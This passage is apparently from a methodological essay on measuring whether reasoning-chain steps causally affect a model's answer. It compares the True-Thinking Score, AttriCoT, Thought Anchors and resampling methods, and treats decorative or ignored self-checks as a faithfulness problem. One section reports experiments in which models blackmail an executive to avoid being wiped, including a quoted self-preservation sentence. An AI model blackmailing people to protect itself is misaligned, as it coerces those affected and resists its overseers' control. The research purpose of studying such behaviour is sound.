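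The next task is to split the chain into steps. Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, because earlier work found that sentences can have different functions in a chain. Software usually splits sentences at full stops, so it can mistake a decimal point for the end of a sentence. This seems to have happened in one of their published examples, where a model calculates the area of a triangle as 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, but the list of low-scoring steps ends the calculation at "1/2 * 3 = 1". Examples on their project page also contain numbers such as "0. 2" and "4. 5". If the software did split 1.5 in two, the early-exit answer after that step relies on a wrong number, and the leftover 5 went into the next step.

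The Tinker recipe splits the chain at numbered lists and at words like "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". This avoids splitting decimals, but step length then depends on how often the model uses those words. *STEP* (2026) tells the model to write each statement on its own line and splits at the line breaks. The boundaries are clean, but the instruction changes the chain, so the results may not apply to how the model reasons without it. *CALM* (2026) splits at paragraph or step boundaries. A paragraph usually keeps a calculation together with the sentence that introduces it, but a single score for the whole paragraph can't show which part mattered.

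### Altering the numbers

Both Zhao and colleagues and Thinking Machines add a random offset of 1 to 3, in either direction, to each number in a step. This is simple and needs no second model. But an offset that is trivial for 1,250 is enormous for 0.2, and the result may not make sense. One example in the revised version of Zhao and colleagues' paper is a trigonometric check that becomes meaningless once its numbers change. Thinking Machines gives an example in which the model counts the whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3, 5 or 7. The step adds the first three counts in this table, subtracts the next three and adds the last:

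| Divisible by | Original count | Perturbed count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 7 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 0 | −2 |

The last count, −2, is impossible because a count can't be negative. A model might treat such a step as a typo and ignore it, which would make the original step seem to have no effect on the answer. It might also rely less on the whole chain, which would make the original step seem important.

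This example has a second problem. The perturbed expression equals 54, the same as the original, because 63 − 7 − 2 = 54. A model that followed the perturbed step exactly would still get the right answer, so the step would seem to have little effect. The offsets cancel out in about 7 percent of possible draws for these seven numbers, and in one out of six for a sum of two numbers.

To see how much this can matter, compare the published perturbation with another possible draw, (35 + 20 + 16) − (5 + 3 + 1) + 2, which equals 64. The probabilities of the answer 54 are invented:

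| Condition | Published draw (equals 54) | Other draw (equals 64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₁(1): original step, intact context | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| S₀(1): perturbed step, intact context | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| S₁(0): original step, perturbed context | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| S₀(0): perturbed step, perturbed context | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| TTS | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The same step gets a score of 0.07 or 0.63, depending on the draw. The recipe makes one draw per step and fixes the random seed, which makes the draw reproducible but no more representative. Averaging over several draws would help. S₁(1) and S₁(0) don't involve the perturbed step, so they can be reused across draws. With one fixed perturbed context, five draws therefore require 12 probabilities, compared with 4 for one draw.

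Both groups instead delete steps that contain no numbers. In an intact context, S₀(1) is then the early-exit probability just before the step, so ATE(1) is the change in the model's confidence from one step to the next. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measure a similar change for every sentence, with or without numbers, by cutting the chain off after each sentence in turn. They call perturbation methods "inherently noisy" because the results depend on how the model interprets the altered text. Truncation avoids this problem because it leaves only text the model wrote itself. But once a model is confident of its answer, a later check can't raise its confidence much, so truncation misses the "or" steps that TTS tries to detect with its second context.

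Another option is to have a language model rewrite the step. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 for this on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge that contain few numbers. A rewrite can turn a true statement into a coherent false one and can alter a context that has no numbers, but somebody has to check the rewrites.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the kind of alteration matters. They altered one step in a chain, let the model continue, and counted how often its final answer was wrong. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion. The five verbal alterations led to wrong answers in 32 to 44 percent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and in 5 to 8 percent on GSM8K, the school-level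 word problems. In a statistical model of all their data, the task accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8 percent.

That second figure is probably too reassuring, because the kind of alteration mattered a great deal where the steps were calculations. On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, numerical alterations led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases, compared with at most 24 percent for verbal ones. Error rates also differ from early-exit probabilities, so a choice that makes little difference to error rates could still move many steps across a cutoff as low as 0.005.

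### Asking for the answer

Zhao and colleagues place the cue inside the reasoning, where the model would otherwise write its next sentence. Scalena and colleagues close the reasoning block first, as does Thinking Machines, which then asks for the answer in a LaTeX box, the usual format for final answers to math problems.

The model was trained to answer after the reasoning block closes, so closing the block should shift more of the probability to actual answers. But in training the block normally closed after complete reasoning, so closing it after three sentences is an unusual input. Putting the cue inside the block avoids this, although the model may keep reasoning instead of answering. Jia and Mu argue against asking for the answer in a separate message, because that would let the model solve the problem again from the question. In all these cases, the cue must go into a copy of the text.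 *CALM*, for example, takes its trial answers on a separate branch, which leaves the original chain unchanged.

The choice of cue can change the scores as well as the baseline probability. TTS is an average of differences, so a cue that halves all four probabilities also halves the score. Step 2 of the pens example would fall from 0.66 to 0.33, and every step scoring between 0.005 and 0.01 would become decorative. Thinking Machines expects the cue to shift mainly the baseline because TTS compares conditions with each other, which would be right if TTS were a ratio.

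### Computing the answer's probability

Zhao and colleagues don't fully specify how they compute the probability of an answer. The Tinker recipe multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.90 as the first token and then gives "4" a probability of 0.96 as the second, the probability of 54 is 0.90 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

Using only the first token would be simpler, but 54 and 58 could then look like the same answer. Scalena and colleagues measure confidence at the first token, so they discard any chain in which a different trial answer begins with the same token as the final one. The rate of these collisions averaged about 9 percent and varied considerably between tasks.

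Multiplying the token probabilities solves this problem but counts only one way of writing the answer. Suppose the answer is one half. After the original step, the model gives "1/2" a probability of 0.90 and "0.5" a probability of 0.05. After the perturbed step, it gives them 0.50 and 0.45. The total probability of the right value is 0.95 both times, but a researcher who tracks only "1/2" finds an effect of 0.40. Adding up the probabilities of the common ways of writing the answer would remove most of this error.

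For multiple-choice questions, *STEP* divides the probability of each option by the total for all options. This corrects for a cue that often leads the model to write something other than an answer, but it can also magnify very small probabilities. If option A has a probability of 0.02 and the other three have 0.01 each, A ends up with 0.40, even though the model had only a 5% chance of naming any option at that point.

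### Results from the original and the revised paper

The best-known TTS results come from testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on chains written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, on AIME problems. Zhao and colleagues found a mean score of about 0.03. Only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent scored above 0.7, a threshold that excludes pure "and" steps.

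These figures imply that a small share of steps accounts for nearly all of the mean. Steps above 0.7 contribute at least 0.023 × 0.7 = 0.016, and those between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute at least 0.041 × 0.3 = 0.012. Together they contribute at least 0.028 of the mean of about 0.03, so the other 94 percent of steps add very little. Zhao and colleagues found the same long-tailed pattern on their other datasets.

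The revised paper adds results for larger models on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME. Nearly 60 percent of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B and about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6.

The cutoff of 0.005 is a convention, and a higher one might be just as reasonable. Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that controls whether the model uses a step, and they tried steps from different score ranges as their examples of true thinking. Steps scoring below 0.03 gave a direction with hardly any effect, much as if they had scored zero. A cutoff of 0.03 would increase the share of steps counted as decorative.

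Experiments that cut chains off early offer one explanation for the long tail. Scalena and colleagues found that a model's confidence usually jumps in a single sentence and stays high afterwards. In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the median ratio of the largest jump to the second-largest was 4.6. If most of the change happens in one sentence, few sentences can have a large early-exit effect in an intact context. The jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the chain in one of Google's Gemma models and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, so the share of low-scoring steps could differ a lot between model families.

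*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens come after the trial answer first matches the final one. The first match can be luck, because a random guess on a question with four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time. This method can therefore mark a model as having settled on an answer before it has. To reduce this risk, some early-stopping methods wait until several trial answers in a row agree.

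The text after the jump still has some influence. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in that text on AIME problems and left the earlier reasoning intact. gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 5 percent of runs when 20 percent of the numbers were altered, and in 28 percent when half were altered. A change in more than a quarter of runs is not negligible, although they read the results as evidence that the later text has little to no impact. Sentences that each have almost no effect when altered alone can have a noticeable effect when altered together, so if 60 percent of a chain is decorative, corrupting all of that 60 percent may still change the answer.

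### The Tinker replication

Thinking Machines scored chains by three models on 50 problems each from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The last two rows of this table follow from multiplying the shares by the number of steps per problem:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Mean TTS | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
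| Steps with TTS of 0.3 or more | 5.7% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Steps with TTS of 0.7 or more | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Decorative steps (0.005 or less) | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Steps with TTS of 0.7 or more, per problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Decorative steps, per problem | 18.8 | 14.9 | 4.0 |

The long tail clearly replicates. For the two Qwen models, the shares above 0.7 are within a point of the original 2.3 percent, while the share for DeepSeek-V3.1 is more than twice as high. The agreement for the Qwen models could easily be a coincidence, because the models, problems, segmentation and cue all differ from the original.

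Thinking Machines concludes that larger models produce less decorative reasoning, but its comparison of the two Qwen models is weak evidence for this. Their decorative shares differ by 4.2 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points if all steps were independent. But steps from the same problem tend to have similar scores, and a correlation of only 0.1 within problems would roughly double the standard error.

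DeepSeek-V3.1 had a much lower decorative share because it wrote far fewer decorative steps. It had no more high-scoring steps per problem than the Qwen models. A percentage of steps can't distinguish a model that uses more of its reasoning from one that writes less, so the counts are worth reporting too. Only one model of this size was tested, and it comes from a different developer, so it's hard to say whether size explains the lower share.

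### Why the figures for self-verification differ so much

Models that write long chains often stop to check their work, typically in a sentence that begins with "Wait". Zhao and colleagues found scores below 0.005 for about 12 percent of these self-verification steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and 21 percent in Nemotron-1.5B. In the Tinker replication, the decorative shares were 56.5 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, 54.7 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 36.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

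Thinking Machines attributes the gap to segmentation. Its markers can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows, and the opening phrase contains nothing that could change the answer. This alone could produce a gap of the observed size. Suppose a model makes 100 checks, each with an opening phrase and a calculation, and ignores 15 of the calculations. If each check counts as one step, 15 percent of the steps are decorative. If the software splits each check in two and counts both parts as self-verification, the same behavior produces 115 decorative steps out of 200 (the 100 openings and 15 of the calculations), or 57.5 percent.

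Still, segmentation may not be the whole explanation. Splitting by sentences also separates an opening phrase from the calculation when the phrase ends in a full stop, as in "Wait, let me re-check." The two rules differ only for sentences such as "Wait, 4 + 4 + 4 is 12, so adding 5 gives 17", where splitting at markers can divide the check but splitting by sentences can't. Isolating the effect of segmentation would require applying both rules to the same chains, with the same model, cue and tracked answer.

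Results also depend on how researchers identify self-verification. In Jia and Mu's experiments, a keyword rule that matched words like "wait" and "actually" also counted altered text that happened to contain them. When they switched to a language model as judge, the results depended heavily on the judge's prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of continuations classified as silently ignoring the altered step, rather than openly correcting it, ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent of those that did not end in a wrong answer.

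Thinking Machines describes self-verification as "often fake", but this is less striking given that, in its own data, self-verification steps were decorative about as often as steps in general. The rates, with self-verification first, were 56.5 and 59.3 percent, 54.7 and 55.1 percent, and 36.3 and 35.1 percent.

Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that a model can ignore a check. When they altered the numbers before the decorative checks, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one, even though the checks could contain enough information to reach the right answer. This rules out the possibility that the checks scored low only because the model could answer from the question alone. However, the altered context contradicts itself.

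*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines an "Aha!" moment more strictly, requiring both a change of direction in the reasoning and a gain in accuracy. Such moments were extremely rare under every threshold tested. This is different from finding a low TTS, because a model may use a check that confirms a correct answer even though the check brings no gain in accuracy.

### Which answer does the recipe score?

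Zhao and colleagues track the reference answer, but the Tinker recipe's documentation describes the outcome as the probability of the correct answer, and the recipe's main function takes that answer as an input. This difference matters for the 30 to 42 percent of problems that the models got wrong. As in the example with 19 pens, a step that leads to a wrong answer may have no effect on the probability of the correct one.

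Thinking Machines finds near-zero scores for every step on wrongly answered problems and interprets this as the model never settling on a viable solution. But the scores would be near zero even if that interpretation were wrong, when the outcome being measured is the correct answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the decorative shares. Take the extreme case in which every step on a wrongly answered problem counts as decorative, and assume that these chains are as long as the others. For Qwen3.5-4B, wrong answers then account for 42 of the 59.3 percentage points. The share on correctly answered problems would be

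(0.593 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.30

The same calculation gives 25 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The true shares are probably higher, since some steps on wrongly answered problems must score above 0.005. But the correction could be larger if wrong chains are longer than average, as they would be when the token limit stops them. Some of DeepSeek-V3.1's apparent advantage may therefore come from its higher accuracy. Scoring the reference answer, or reporting right and wrong answers separately, would show whether it does.

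### The problems behind the percentage

The share of decorative steps also depends on which problems the researchers include. Du and colleagues expect steps to add less on easy datasets, and on those that may be in a model's training data, because the model hardly needs its reasoning there. MATH dates from 2021, so the training data of recent models very likely includes many of its problems.

Jia and Mu's results for Gemma-2-9B, an older Google model, fit this expectation. Altered steps led to wrong answers in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, where the model's accuracy was 86.5 percent, and in 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, where its accuracy was 57.9 percent. They used different alterations on the two datasets, which could explain part of the gap. But with numerical alterations alone, the rate of wrong answers still rose from 3.9 percent on GSM8K to 64.5 percent on the multi-step arithmetic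 problems.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found about as many low scores on AIME as on easier problems, and conclude that difficulty doesn't necessarily make reasoning more faithful. The two findings are compatible because Jia and Mu measured errors in the final answer after the model continues, while Zhao and colleagues used early-exit answers, which tend to give low scores to the early steps of long AIME chains. Jia and Mu also found a much weaker relationship with difficulty for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model behind the AIME figures, because it seldom carried an altered step through to a wrong answer.

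Excluding problems also affects the results. Jia and Mu keep only problems that the model originally solved in at least three steps. Scalena and colleagues drop problems that the model can solve without a chain, and require the chain to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Scalena and colleagues' criteria remove many chains whose steps could hardly have affected the answer, so the share of decorative steps in their sample would not be comparable with the share across all problems.

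### A checklist for a reported figure

1. **Outcome.** Did the researchers track the reference answer or the correct one? If the correct one, look for separate results on problems the model got wrong.
2. **Segmentation.** Ask for several example steps, including some with decimals, and for the number of steps per problem. A conclusion that survives a second way of splitting the same chains deserves more trust.
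3. **Perturbation.** Read some altered steps and work out what they now imply. Look for separate scores for deleted, renumbered and rewritten steps, and for the number of random draws per step.
4. **Cue and probability.** All four probabilities should be available, not just the score. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.001 in every condition, a low score says little about the step.
5. **Answer extraction.** The probe should reproduce the model's real answer at the end of a full chain. Du and colleagues excluded responses whose official score disagreed with reruns of the complete response, or whose last step had too few usable reruns. This affected between 0.3 and 6 percent of responses, depending on the experiment.
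6. **Problems.** How accurate is the model with and without a chain, might it have seen the problems in training, and which chains did the researchers leave out?
7. **Uncertainty.** Error bars should treat the problem as the unit of sampling. Fifty problems with 30 steps each contain much less information than 1,500 independent steps.
8. **Cutoff.** See whether the conclusion holds at 0.01 and 0.03 as well as at 0.005.

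## Holding later steps fixed or letting the model write them again

The True-Thinking Score uses early-exit answers, so it leaves out whatever a step contributes through later reasoning. Researchers who want to include the later steps can keep them word for word and estimate a direct effect, or have the model write them again and estimate a total effect. Keeping them takes much less computation. Bogdan and colleagues worked with chains that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Continuing such a chain 100 times from every sentence would require generating about 30 million tokens. Deleting each sentence in turn and running the model on the rest takes 144 passes and generates no new tokens.

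### AttriCoT: effects between all pairs of steps

Wei and colleagues presented a fixed-text method called AttriCoT at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It splits the question, the chain and the final answer into units, and builds a structural causal model in which each unit the model wrote depends on the units before it. The equation for unit t is

log P(unit t | earlier units) = γₜ + Σⱼ βⱼₜ Iⱼ + uₜ

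Iⱼ is 1 if the earlier unit j is present and 0 if the researcher has deleted it, βⱼₜ is the effect of unit j on unit t, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ is noise. In practice, AttriCoT uses the average log probability per token, so that long units don't count for more than short ones.

Suppose the pens question has two units and the model writes three steps and an answer. AttriCoT deletes each of the six units in turn and runs the model on the remaining text. A single pass gives the probability of every token, so deleting step 1 shows its effect on step 2, step 3 and the answer at once. Six passes, plus one for the unaltered text, give all 14 effects of one unit on a later step or the answer. With five units in the question and 101 in the output, 107 passes give 5,555 effects.

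AttriCoT then estimates the βs by linear regression. With single deletions, each β equals the log probability of unit t in the full text minus its log probability without unit j. The equation implies that the effects of several deletions add up, but single deletions can't test this. If two steps both give the number 12, deleting either one alone might lower the log probability of "12 + 5 = 17" by 0.1, while deleting both lowers it by 2. AttriCoT would give each step an effect of 0.1.

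A version that uses more compute also deletes as many pairs of units as there are units. In a text of 100 units, that covers 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it would usually miss the two steps with the 12. Even if it deleted that pair, the equation has no term for their interaction. On GSM8K, the extra passes improved the results by less than 1 percent.

To evaluate AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues deleted the units with the highest scores, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measured how far the log probability of the target unit fell. They summarized the falls as the area under a curve. AttriCoT had a larger area than the fixed-text method of Bogdan and colleagues for nearly every combination of four models and five datasets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, for example, the area was 231 for AttriCoT and 196 for the fixed-text method.

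This test favors AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity as AttriCoT's scores. If the researcher deletes only one unit, no other method can beat AttriCoT, whose top unit is by definition the one whose deletion causes the largest fall. The results for larger deletions are more informative, since they show that the effects of single deletions predict the effects of joint ones better than the alternatives do. But they don't show how the model would have reasoned without a step. If deleting "3 × 4 = 12" makes "12 + 5 = 17" less likely, the model would probably have written something else there, but AttriCoT's scores don't show what it would have written.

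A step's influence drops quickly over the next few steps and then levels off. The question has the most influence on the first steps, less on those that follow, and more again somewhere between the middle and the last fifth of the chain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question, but they haven't yet tested this.

Bogdan and colleagues compared direct and total effects in 20 chains. To measure direct effects, they kept the text fixed, blocked attention (the mechanism through which the network uses earlier tokens) to one sentence, and measured how the network's predictions changed in each later sentence. The correlation with total effects, measured by regenerating the text, was positive in 19 of the 20 chains but averaged only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, as expected, since there are fewer indirect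 routes between them. Sampling noise in the regenerated runs also lowers the correlation, but ranking steps by direct effect is still a poor substitute for ranking them by total effect.

### Thought Anchors: making sure the replacement is different

To measure total effects, Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a step to change the answer. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain and continued each one 100 times from every sentence.

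In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and then to 19 bits. The share of runs with the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13. Early-exit answers don't show this jump, because at that point the model has decided to convert the number but hasn't yet done so.

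Comparing runs that start just before a sentence with runs that start just after it can still understate the sentence's importance, because the model may write the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. They convert both sentences into vectors with a small embedding model and count them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data.

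The filter changes the comparison condition in a way that is easy to work out. Let π be the probability that the model writes an equivalent step, Q the probability of the tracked answer after such a step, and Q′ the probability after a different one. The probability before the step is then

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′

and subtracting this from Q gives

Q − V = (1 − π)(Q − Q′)

The left side is the advantage Du and colleagues use, which compares the step with the model's average continuation. The last bracket is the effect relative to a different step. In the pens example, the advantage of the correct product was 0.0195 and the model wrote that product 95 percent of the time, so the effect relative to a different step is 0.0195 / 0.05 = 0.39, the same figure we got earlier by comparing the step with the error alone. Du and colleagues prove the relationship for exact matches between steps, but don't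 use the filtered version because it is hard to decide when two steps are really different.

They also describe a case where the two measures disagree completely. A strong model evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and never makes a mistake, wherever a researcher restarts it. A step that evaluates one piece is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have evaluated that piece correctly anyway. Corrupting the step might still have led to a wrong answer.

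Filtering can leave too few runs for a reliable estimate. With π = 0.95, only about five of 100 runs contain a different step, and a share of around 0.6 estimated from five runs has a standard error of 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such runs. The problem affects calculations most, because the model tends to write them the same way each time, whereas plans and expressions of doubt vary more.

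The embedding model may also have trouble with numbers. "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 × 4 = 14" have almost the same wording, so the filter could discard the second as a paraphrase of the first. Both problems make it plausible that calculations scored lower than plans in these experiments partly because their replacements repeated the original step's content, although the same pattern appeared in a second model.

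### How many runs a comparison needs

If a researcher runs each condition n times and the tracked answer appears with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With both probabilities near 0.5 and 50 runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.10. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level.

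| Both probabilities near | Runs per condition | Standard error | 95% margin | Effect detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.100 | ±0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.071 | ±0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.060 | ±0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.042 | ±0.08 | 0.12 |

Even 100 runs per sentence are too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.1. With probabilities near 0.5, detecting it takes 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392 runs per condition.

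Longer chains produce more false positives when every step is tested. If none of the 200 steps in a chain has any effect, about ten will still pass a test at the 5 percent level. Neighboring estimates also share data, because the runs from after step 7 are the runs from before step 8. If the average from those runs is 0.1 too high by chance, the estimated effect of step 7 will be 0.1 too high and that of step 8 will be 0.1 too low.

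Noise also inflates the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use, because the divergence can't be negative. Two batches of 100 runs with the same underlying 50 percent success rate will have a divergence of about 0.01 on average.

### Pooling runs to find the steps that matter

Du and colleagues have only 50 runs per step, so they pool neighboring steps to get more precise estimates. They assume that the probability of the reference answer stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use a changepoint algorithm to find the jumps. If the probability is level over 25 steps, the estimate for that stretch uses 1,250 runs. They call a step *consequential* if the jump there is larger than 0.1 with at least 95 percent probability and can be clearly located at that one step. Of 17,310 candidate jumps, 10,061 met the size criterion, and 7,563 of those also met the location criterion.

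Their check on this procedure is convincing. They split the 50 runs at each point in half, looked for consequential steps in one half, and tested those steps in the other. Between 97 and 99 percent were consequential there too. When they tested each step separately, only 10 to 36 percent were. If steps are ranked by single before-and-after comparisons with 50 runs, many of the top ones will probably be noise.

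The procedure's main weakness is in handling gradual change. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81 percent of the time. Du and colleagues found signs of such gradual change in 2 to 13 percent of chains, most often with thinking mode on.

In the geometry problem, one self-check found a sign error and a similar one changed nothing. The jump from about 52 to 94 percent would be clear even without pooling, because its standard error is about 8 percentage points with 50 runs on each side.

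Steps like the one that found the sign error are rare. In responses by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 1.8 percent of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5 percent with it on. This doesn't show that the other steps are decorative in the sense of the True-Thinking Score, because the comparison here is not with a corrupted step.

A hint can make nearly every step inconsequential. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of responses contained a consequential step. When the researchers added to the prompt that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, 15 percent did.

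This can be consistent with the finding of Macar and colleagues that a hint shapes many small choices throughout a chain. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they reran the model, so the model was already likely to give the hinted answer and no single step could add much. Macar and colleagues moved the reasoning text into a prompt without the hint, so the hint could influence the answer only through that text. Small effects that build up gradually would also tend to fall below the threshold of 0.1.

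### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Rerunning a model 50 times from every step takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if another model could find the consequential steps by reading the response. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges. They gave each judge the question, the full response and one step, and had it estimate the step's advantage.

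They scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. Guessing scores about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the main datasets and 0.080 on a separate competition. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels contain sampling error. They estimated the practical ceiling at around 0.6 by comparing one half of the runs with the other.

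Training the judges on measured effects helped, but mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. On the main datasets, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 for these responses and 0.065 to 0.10 for responses that ended in a correct answer. Du and colleagues point out that part of this gap may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

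Fixed-text experiments support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues asked language models to rank earlier units by importance. On GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best of these rankers reached an area of 136, compared with 231 for AttriCoT.

I think these results reflect the target as much as the judges. A step's advantage depends on what this model would otherwise have written, which the transcript doesn't show. A judge could see that a step is essential to the argument and still be wrong about its advantage. The judges were also small by current standards, and without training the larger ones generally did better. After training, though, the larger ones were hardly better than the smallest, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

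### Text the model would not have written

Self-advantage uses only text that the model writes itself. Most other experiments insert text that the model might never have written at that point, such as a wrong number or a sentence of doubt. Macar and colleagues tested how much this difference matters.

The researchers used a fictional scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took reasoning chains from this scenario, and from a similar one about whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that might change the model's decision by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative.

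The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' chains or from the same model's chains in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the insertion point many times and picked continuations with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little, with most effects close to zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar at the most influential positions in a chain and at random ones.

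The model's immediate reaction tells a less tidy story. Macar and colleagues classified what happened in the text right around each insertion, and repeated the exercise on math problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no reaction | Blackmail: change of plan | Math: no reaction | Math: change of plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
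| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often, but it changed its plan almost equally often with all four kinds of sentence. On the math problems, it ignored on-policy sentences the most and handwritten ones the least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

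This matters for the True-Thinking Score, whose perturbed steps are off-policy and mostly mathematical. If off-policy edits generally had weak effects, the score would make too many steps look decorative. The blackmail results suggest that such edits do have weak effects on decisions about what to do, but the math results give no clear reason to expect the same for calculations.

It is also unclear why on-policy sentences have larger effects. One of them, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the sentence before it, while a handwritten one like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. The on-policy sentences may therefore have larger effects because they are more specific, not because the model was more likely to write them. In a further test, an AI agent that could see token probabilities wrote the insertions, but their effects were still smaller than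 those of on-policy sentences, so a high token probability is evidently not enough to produce the larger effects.

The sentence about speculation also shows why a single run is weak evidence. With the same prefix and inserted sentence, the model continued as before in one run and switched to writing to the board in another.

### Content that comes back

To measure how persistently a model restates a removed sentence, Macar and colleagues compute the sentence's *resilience*:

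1. Remove the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the text off just before the new sentence, continue from there, and add 1 to the score.
4. Repeat until no similar sentence appears, or until a preset limit.

They then estimate the sentence's effect from runs in which its content stays absent to the end. Discarding the other runs can bias this estimate, especially for very resilient content.

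The researchers applied this to four reasoning models, using 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail and 100 runs from each sentence. With a single removal, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers required that the removed content not reappear, plans, such as a decision to threaten the executive with exposure, stood out. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds of removal. Their effect was a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which could be sampling noise.

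Macar and colleagues read the self-preservation sentences as rationalizations that do little to cause the blackmail. That seems right for the sentences, but it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role. The scenario's prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so the motive could influence the plan without acting through a sentence in the chain. The researchers also caution that their method doesn't reveal the model's internal state.

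### Does repair hide a step's effect?

Zhao and colleagues chose early-exit answers partly because a model that rewrites its later steps can correct an inserted error. In Jia and Mu's experiments, the model openly corrected the altered step in 27 percent of continuations, according to their main judge.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh audited an agent built on GPT-4o by letting it rewrite the later steps after a change to the first. The audit replaces the agent's first step with one that contradicts it, an intervention written as do(s = s′), and the agent writes the rest again. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rates how similar the new answer is to the old one. If the contradiction is strong but the answers are nearly the same, the audit records a violation of faithfulness.

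| Type of question | Mean similarity of answers | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Math | 0.671 | 20% |

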